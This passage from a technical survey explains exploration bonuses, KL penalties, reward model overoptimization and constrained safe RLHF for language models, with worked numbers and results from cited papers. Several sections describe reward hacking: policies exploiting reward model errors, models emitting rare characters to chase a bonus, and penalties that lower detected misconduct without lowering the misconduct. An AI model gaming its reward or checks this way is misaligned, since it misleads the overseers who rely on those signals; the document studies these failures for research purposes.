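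One control experiment helps show how much of the gain could be noise. Liu and colleagues put all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes into a single cluster, so every wrong answer to a question had the same penalty. Each group then contains only two reward values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so this version should train exactly like DAPO. It scored 55.1%, compared with 55.6% for DAPO. Full MEDS scored 56.5% on this model, and its 0.9-point lead over DAPO is not much larger than the 0.5-point difference between the two equivalent methods. The 3.6-point gain on Qwen3-8B is better evidence that MEDS helps.

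The clusters are rough. Liu and colleagues had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sort 800 wrong responses into 11 types of error, then compared its grouping of each pair of responses with that of MEDS. The two agreed on 61.2% of pairs. Treating all mistakes as one cluster gave 45.2% agreement, so Claude had put 45.2% of pairs in the same type. Treating every pair as different would therefore have given 54.8% agreement, only 6.4 points less than MEDS.

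### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove that penalising repeated errors never lowers the expected task reward. The proof compares the policy after one update with and without the penalty. The penalty multiplies the probability of each repeated mistake by a factor below 1, and all probabilities are then scaled up to add to 1 again.

For example, an update without the penalty might leave the model with a 40% chance of a correct answer, 30% of a familiar mistake and 30% of a new one. If the penalty halves the chance of the familiar mistake to 15%, the three chances add up to 85%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the chance of a correct answer to 47% and the chance of a new mistake to 35%.

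The proof assumes that the average task reward stays level or falls as the number of repetitions rises. This assumption holds if every answer is either right or wrong and only wrong answers count as repetitions. It can fail with partial credit, because a common mistake may be nearly right and earn more reward than a rare, nonsensical one. It can also fail if the answer checker keeps rejecting a correct answer, which then enters the memory as a frequent mistake.

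The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of every response independently and finds the exact optimum of a reward with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model. DAPO has no KL penalty. In a real network, the same parameters affect many responses, so an update against one mistake can also make correct answers less likely.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that memory is useful. The same argument applies to a penalty on every mistake, or on mistakes chosen at random, because all of these penalties move probability from wrong answers to other answers. The case for penalising repeated mistakes specifically therefore depends on the experiments.

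### How the two terms compare

To put the plain bonus and the MEDS penalty on the same scale, suppose both apply directly to a task reward of 1 or 0, with a weight of 0.2 for the bonus and a cap of 0.2 for the penalty.

| Response | Change from the plain bonus | Change from MEDS |
|---|---|---|
| New correct answer | +0.20 | 0 |
| Correct answer seen 100 times | +0.02 | 0 |
| New mistake | +0.20 | 0 |
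| Mistake seen 16 times | +0.05 | −0.20 |

The bound on loss from the first section applies to each term while the counts or the memory are held fixed. With the plain bonus, the best policy can lose up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points of accuracy. On a question that the model solves 15% of the time, it would earn 0.2 per answer if it never ran out of new wrong answers, more than the 0.15 it averages from correct ones. Once every available answer has appeared at least 16 times, the bonus is at most 0.05, so the loss is at most five points.

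The bonus shrinks slowly. In Song and colleagues' runs on the easier set, 700 updates gave each question about 190 attempts. If these were spread evenly over 50 answers, each answer would get about four attempts, and the bonus would still be at half its full value. Their method is safer than adding the bonus directly to the task reward, because GRPO divides the task reward by a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which at least doubles its weight relative to the bonus.

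For MEDS the bound is tighter, because correct answers carry no penalty. Let P be the policy with the highest total and Q the most accurate one, with accuracy T(Q). The penalty can add nothing to P's total and can cost Q at most 0.2 for each wrong answer, so

T(Q) − T(P) ≤ 0.2 × (1 − T(Q)).

If Q is right 60% of the time, P is right at least 52% of the time. P can be less accurate than Q. For example, if all of Q's mistakes are familiar, Q's total is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is lower than the 0.55 scored by a policy that is right 55% of the time and makes only new mistakes. If Q is always right, P is always right too.

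Unlike the bonus, the penalty does not fade, because the memory only grows. But once all the model's usual mistakes have reached the cap, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out of the advantages as it did in the single-cluster experiment.

Comparison within a group can also turn this penalty into a reward for new mistakes. Suppose one of 16 attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1, 14 make a familiar mistake and get −0.2, and one makes a new mistake and gets 0. The mean reward is −0.11. The new mistake is above the mean and gets an advantage of +0.39, so training makes it more likely. Song and colleagues' bonus cannot do this in a group that contains a correct answer, because they add it after GRPO has calculated the advantages.

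### Rewarding only new correct answers

Other methods withhold the bonus from wrong answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that variety is much easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems. In *ExTra* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues store earlier responses to each question and give a correct response a larger bonus the less it resembles the most similar stored one. On Qwen3-1.7B, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.1% with GRPO to 51.1%. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%.

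A bonus of this kind needs no exception for groups in which every answer is correct, because its signal is never negative. But it has no effect on groups in which every answer is wrong, where Song and colleagues' bonus is most useful. Hu and colleagues handle those groups separately, by having the model continue from a promising part of a failed solution. With both methods, the model reached 52.0% accuracy and solved 73.2% of problems within 16 attempts.

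In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) allow a bonus for wrong answers but cap it at a fraction of the size of the task advantage, so a negative advantage stays negative. When every attempt fails, the task advantage is 0 and the cap removes the bonus. They apply pseudo-counts to the reasoning tokens, which gives the model many more ways to appear original than counting final answers would. They therefore filter out repetition, needless blocks of code and "rare characters generated solely to chase the bonus". Adding the bonus with these safeguards raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO.

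## A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The proof for MEDS assumes a KL penalty, whose reference model is usually a copy of the model saved just before reinforcement learning. Developers commonly use this penalty when they train on human preferences. People cannot rate every response a model writes during training, so they compare a limited number of response pairs. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, whose score serves as the task reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a policy that maximises this score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty helps keep the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is fairly accurate.

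KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. If the reference gives one of two answers 10% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or 0.51. If the trained model always gives that answer, the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Identical models have a divergence of 0.

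Training then pushes up

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β is the weight of the penalty. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so developers can charge the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end.

### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula. Let

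π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect the first part. The second part is highest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

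Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference gives the better one 10% of the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the better answer gets a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, and the worse one keeps 0.9, so even a perfectly trained model, π*, would give the better answer only 0.27/1.17, or about 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, the better answer's weight is 0.1 × e^10, or about 2,203, and π* gives it 99.96% of the time. The penalty therefore changes which model is optimal, as well as how training reaches it.

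A weight of 1 is unusually high. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses it as a stress test and gives 0.04 as a typical value for tasks with checkable answers. At 0.04, π* would give the worse answer about once in eight billion attempts.

### Training against an imperfect reward model

A weaker penalty is better only as long as the reward is right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible answers. The best answer has a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores it 0.8. The reward model gives its top score of 1 to an answer with a true reward of 0.1. The starting model gives that answer 0.5% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.31. As β falls, the average true reward under π* rises to about 0.67, near β = 0.17, and then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises the reward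 model's score always gives the answer with a true reward of 0.1.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in trained language models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained policies on the proxy scores and tracked the gold score.

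With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). By the time d is e times as large, which means about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peaks came later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence.

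Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, as stopping the run early would have done. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Even without a KL penalty, PPO limits how far the policy moves in each update.

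Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, so doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

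√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes log M, further movement brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. The data requirement is steep: if the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and √log M fitted far better than M or √M. In several tests, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the exact form is uncertain. They selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

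### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that some kinds of reward error make the penalty ineffective at any weight. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for wealth and financial returns.

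The argument has four steps:

1. Take the reference model's responses and pick a high reward level t. Raise the total probability of all responses above t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scale the others down to make room.
2. These responses earn more than t and occur with probability c/t, so the average reward rises by at least about c, however high t is.
3. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log((c/t)/p), where p is the reference model's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, −log p grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards 0 as t rises.
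4. If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference must have almost the same average V.

The policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward, incur almost no penalty and be no more useful than the starting model. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 with two kinds of tail.

| Reward level t | New chance of exceeding t | Heavy tail, p = 1/t³ | Light tail, p = e^(−t) |
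|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The same gain in reward always incurs a penalty of about 10 with the light tail, but the penalty falls almost to zero with the heavy tail. The formula for π* also does not apply with the heavy tail, because Z is infinite for every β and no best policy exists.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded. Weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

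Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Including the best sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. This suggests that heavy tails do not explain the falling gold scores in the 2022 experiments. They suspect that the proxy's errors in those experiments depended on the true value, so that the responses it overrated most were also bad.

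### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program checks the answer, the reward is usually bounded and there is no reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other recipes that omit it, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and MiMo. The developers of Skywork-OR1 compared runs with and without the penalty. With it, the divergence soon fell towards 0 and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

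*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best policy under the penalty, π*, always falls short of the highest possible accuracy. At a weight of 0.04, however, the gap is tiny. On a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, π* is right more than 99.99% of the time, so the formula for π* does not explain the harm. The harm probably happens during training, before the model reaches π*. If the penalty is a separate term in the objective, as it often is, it is the only part of GRPO's update in groups where every attempt fails, and it pulls the model back to the reference.

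*Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty for long training runs, because it keeps outputs varied and makes the model less likely to overfit to misleading rewards. The penalty gradually came to dominate the updates, however, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. These resets also weaken the tie to the original model. If each round reached its best policy, k rounds at weight β would end at

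π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β) / Z,

the same policy as one round at weight β/k. In the two-answer example, ten rounds at β = 1 would take the better answer to 99.96%, just as one round at β = 0.1 does.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the training data, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping updates small than for staying near the starting model.

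DeepSeek-AI sets the penalty's weight separately for each kind of task. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. The usual estimate of the divergence could also produce very large, noisy updates for tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference, so DeepSeek-AI corrected it. Some of the disagreement over the penalty may therefore come from how developers compute it.

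### Effects on variety

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when every correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that writes many different ones. In theory, the KL penalty favours the more varied model. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so they keep their original proportions. If there are two correct solutions, and the reference writes one 9% of the time and the other 1%, a model trained with a weak penalty should write them about 90% and 10% of the time.

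Small differences in reward can undo this. Suppose a length penalty gives the rarer solution 0.2 more reward than the common one. At β = 0.04, this difference multiplies the rarer solution's odds against the common one by e^5, or about 148, and raises its share from 10% to 94%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with a weak penalty, the target itself often concentrates on few answers, even when correct answers earn equal rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents complete collapse, because π* never reduces an answer's probability to 0. But at β = 0.1 the worse answer keeps a probability of only 0.04%, which adds little variety in practice.

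Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the penalties experimentally in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the BIRD benchmark, then tested it on BIRD, on Spider, another database benchmark, and on mathematics. Besides the usual penalty, they tried forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula and averages over responses from the reference model. It penalises the policy for no longer giving answers that the reference would have given. In every column but the first, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

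| Training | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The usual penalty preserved some variety on the trained task but gave the worst results in mathematics. Training computes the penalty only on the training prompts, so it does not directly protect other skills, but this does not explain why the model did worse in mathematics than with no penalty. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the usual penalty lowered the multi-attempt average from 51.8% to 49.6% for Llama and left Qwen2.5-Math-7B about level with GRPO.

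The comparison also favours forward KL because Li and colleagues applied it only to prompts that the starting model already answered reliably, with no penalty on the harder ones. If applied to every prompt, forward KL would preserve wrong answers too. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, its best policy still gives the worse answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% under the usual penalty. Forward KL doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a policy trained with it also ends up almost entirely on one strategy if that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

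How well the penalty works also depends on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the penalty preserves variety when the starting model is capable but can limit how much a weak one improves. Experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) are consistent with this. On a planning task where the starting model already produced varied solutions, a penalty weight of 0.3 kept that variety, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. A rival method that retrains the model on its earlier correct solutions reached 79.7% with much less variety. On a mathematics task, the model trained with the same penalty weight solved only 20.7% within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for the rival method.

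## Safety penalties with fixed and adjustable weights

The KL penalty reduces the reward as the model moves away from the reference model. Developers can also penalise harmful responses by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each one. A harmful response can then still increase the total reward if it earns more than the penalty subtracts. A constraint instead sets a limit, such as harmful help in at most 5% of responses, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding it.

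### Prices that are too low or too high

Suppose a chatbot could answer everything, answer selectively or refuse everything. Its overall reward is its average helpfulness minus λ times the share of its responses that are harmful.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmful responses | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.9 | 20% | 0.70 | −0.10 | −3.10 |
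| Answer selectively | 0.7 | 4% | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, answering everything scores best, because it adds 0.2 of helpfulness and only 0.16 in penalties compared with the selective policy. At λ = 20, refusing everything scores best, because the penalties for the selective policy's few harmful responses exceed its helpfulness. The selective policy scores best only when λ is between 1.25 and 17.5.

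A limit of 5% excludes the first policy, and the selective policy is the more helpful of the remaining two. The designers don't need to know how much the policies differ in helpfulness to set this limit. If the selective policy's helpfulness were 0.5, the lowest workable penalty weight would double to 2.5, but the 5% limit would still exclude the first policy.

### Adjusting the price during training

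The constrained problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost (here the share of harmful responses) and d the limit. The usual method turns the limit back into a price and adjusts that price as training goes on. It uses the function

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe two alternating steps:

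1. Hold λ fixed and update the policy to raise L. This is ordinary training on the reward minus λ times the cost, because λd is the same for every policy.
2. Measure the average cost of recent responses and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

For example, say the chatbot's training starts with λ = 1, d = 0.05 and η = 2. Answering everything scores best and gives 20% harmful responses, so λ rises by 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.3 to 1.3. The selective policy now scores higher, at 0.648 against 0.640. Its 4% rate of harmful responses is below the 5% limit, so the next update lowers λ by 0.02.

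If training always switches to the best policy for the current λ, λ keeps falling until it drops below 1.25, and the chatbot then answers everything again. The example settles into a cycle of 16 updates, with 20% harmful responses at one update and 4% at the other 15. The average is exactly 5%, but a developer who saves the model at the 20% update gets the harmful policy. Real models change more gradually, but their multipliers can oscillate too.

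*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual guarantees cover only the average over training, and that developers cannot average the parameters of a large model. It proposes a penalty with a fixed weight on only the excess over the limit, λ max(J_C − d, 0). In the chatbot example, the selective policy is then best for any λ above 1.33. Raising λ further never makes refusing everything best, because the selective policy incurs no penalty. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the multiplier and proves convergence for two algorithms. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) imposes the stricter requirement that every policy run during training stay within the limits.

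### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the multiplier method to training on human preferences. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

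Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. Their update works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit).

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. An average cost of −1 would be 2 above the limit, so ln λ would rise by 0.08, bringing λ to about 1.08. The cost's share of the combined weight, λ/(1 + λ), would grow from 50% to 52%.

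Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an open chat model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses and rankings, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy further. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model with prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, and added the prompts that succeeded to the data. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

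Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's. Human judges also found the third-round model much more helpful, so its lower rate of harmful responses did not come simply from refusing everything.

The change over three rounds reflects new data as well as the multiplier, so a comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They call this reward shaping, although it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the responses from Safe RLHF. They tested no weight between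 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist, but finding it would take more training runs, which the multiplier is meant to avoid.

### Safe on average

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. They also started training from a model whose average cost was within the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer.

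They replaced each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe responses count as 0 and cannot offset unsafe ones. The example then averages 2.5 and exceeds the limit. In their experiment, this reduced unsafe responses. But the average can never fall below 0, so a multiplier updated in the usual way can only rise. If the cost model flags some harmless responses as unsafe, the multiplier keeps growing, which may make the model refuse too much.

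Girgis and colleagues avoid offsetting by counting each violation as 1 and everything else as 0. The limit then caps the violation rate, but all the permitted violations could still fall on one kind of request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the separate objection that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even its average limit.

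Every version also depends on the cost model's accuracy. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third.

### A successor for GRPO

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested limits of this kind on a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The limits allowed harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals on at most 10% of benign ones. Another language model scored the responses during training.

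GRPO caused the first problem. On a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 + λ, so raising the multiplier λ has no effect. In Han's runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of responses to new adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% after training without limits.

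Girgis and colleagues analysed the general case, in which raising one multiplier also changes the relative influence of the reward and the other costs. They solve this by standardising the reward and each cost separately within the group before applying the weights. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for models that control robots.

Han adopted this repair but ran into a second problem because the scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points. Comparing responses only requires the scorer to rank them correctly, but enforcing a limit also requires its average to be right. If the scorer overstates a rate by b and the multiplier settles, the true rate ends up at the limit minus b. Han's limit was 10%, so the true refusal rate would have had to reach −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of benign requests, and this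 pressure against refusing made the harm limit harder to meet.

A separate language model labelled about 200 responses for each of the two rates, and Han used these labels to fit a curve that converts scores into actual rates. The penalties and limits use the corrected scores. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training | Harmful responses | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
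| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected version gave fewer harmful responses than GRPO in every run. The refusal figures come from only 100 benign requests, chosen because they look risky. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful responses to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of those benign requests.

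Han also compared fixed and adjustable weights, using a more accurate scorer. With a 10% harm limit, the adjustable weight, or multiplier, peaked at about 2 and ended at about 1.4, and 7.6% of responses were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave a similar 8.1%, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no penalty, so copying the final multiplier into a new run would have failed. A fixed weight of 2 also did not work as well with the less accurate scorer, where it gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the corrected limits. These results come from single runs. When the 10% limit was tested over three runs, it lowered harm by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 percentage points.

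Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it. When Han tightened the harm limit to 5%, the multiplier was still rising at the end of training and 6.5% of responses were harmful.

### Limits on the reward itself

Developers can also limit how far training pushes a reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their reward combined METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reply, with an intent score, which measures whether the reply has the same purpose, such as asking or informing.

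Training on either reward component alone first raised and then lowered a separate evaluation score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for single reward models. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. They then plotted the evaluation score against both components and fitted a surface. Because the components are correlated, the surface peaked at a different point from the two proxy points found separately.

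When two variables are correlated, the turning point measured for one depends on how the other changes. Suppose quality is −(x − 3)² − (y − 2)², which is highest at x = 3 and y = 2, and both variables start at 0. If training raises x while y stays fixed, quality peaks at x = 3. If y rises as fast as x, quality peaks at x = 2.5, and if y rises twice as fast, at x = 1.4.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint proxy points, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, as limits. Their most successful method required the model to reach both values exactly while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The multipliers could be negative, so a component became a penalty once its score was too high. Noise made the multipliers unstable, so the researchers kept them between −1 and 1.

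This method and a variant that treated the values as minimums achieved higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights. The researchers tuned both approaches equally, using ten runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did using the separately measured turning points. The constrained method remained more stable with three times as much training.

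One constrained method, which maximised both components while keeping them below their limits, did not help. It did worse than the other two, probably because its aims conflict.

Moskovitz and colleagues evaluated the replies with a score that combined automatic measures of wording and variety, without human judges. They chose this score because training on either reward component would eventually lower it. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold a model near the point where a score starts to fall, if that point is known. It does not show where human judgements would start to fall, and finding that point requires some access to the true measure of quality.

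### Sizing a penalty for each group

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, set the price separately for each GRPO group. They trained models for creative writing, where a response may be well written but break a rule such as a word limit. One model scores the writing and another checks the rules. If k of n responses break a rule, each of these loses at least

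δ = (n(r_max + m) − S) / (n − k),

where r_max is the highest score among them, S is the sum of all scores and m is a safety margin. This puts every rule-breaking response at least m below the new group mean, so its advantage is negative.

In their example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a rule. With m = 1, δ is (27 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so training makes the second response less likely. A fixed penalty of 1 would have left it at 7, above the mean of 6, so training would have made it more likely.

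The rule-breaking response still has a higher advantage than the dull one (−0.46 against −0.93). The penalty also lowers the group's mean, so training discourages the dull response less than before, when its advantage was −1.41. When every response in a group breaks a rule, no penalty can put them all below the group's mean, so Liao and colleagues discard the group.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

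| Training | Writing score | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed equal weights | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

RLMR beat fixed equal weights on all three measures. Most of the improvement in writing came from filtering out uninformative groups, and most of the improvement in following instructions came from the penalty. Liao and colleagues tried only one fixed weighting, so they did not rule out a better one. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RLMR improved writing but lowered the ComplexBench score from 53.9% to 52.4%. Human judges preferred RLMR to fixed weights in 33.5% of comparisons, with ties counted separately. The advertised win rate of 72.75% does not appear in the detailed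 results.

### Fixed penalties in medical question answering

Tarek and Beheshti used fixed weights of 1.0 for the answer, 0.5 for the penalty on answering without reasoning, and 0.3 for the penalty on text outside the reasoning section. A program detects missing reasoning by measuring how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The other penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

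An answer earns 1 if it is correct and in the right format, 0 if only the format is right, and −1 if both are wrong. The formula gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, so it can't show whether a model would gain reward by breaking the format.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions. They tested the models on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from a different health benchmark. Each cell compares fine-tuning without the penalties with training that includes them.

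| Model and test | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same source | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen, different source | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama, same source | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama, different source | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

The penalties appear to have helped Qwen, but Llama became less accurate and broke the format more often on the unfamiliar questions. With so few questions, the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

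The violation rates come from the same detectors that set the penalties, and penalising detected misconduct can reduce how often it is detected without reducing the misconduct itself. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses, and they chose the penalised Llama model more than five times as often as the original. This comparison did not depend on the detectors, but the original model had not been fine-tuned, so the other training may explain the preference as much as the penalties do.

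## A readability reward that stopped a translator translating

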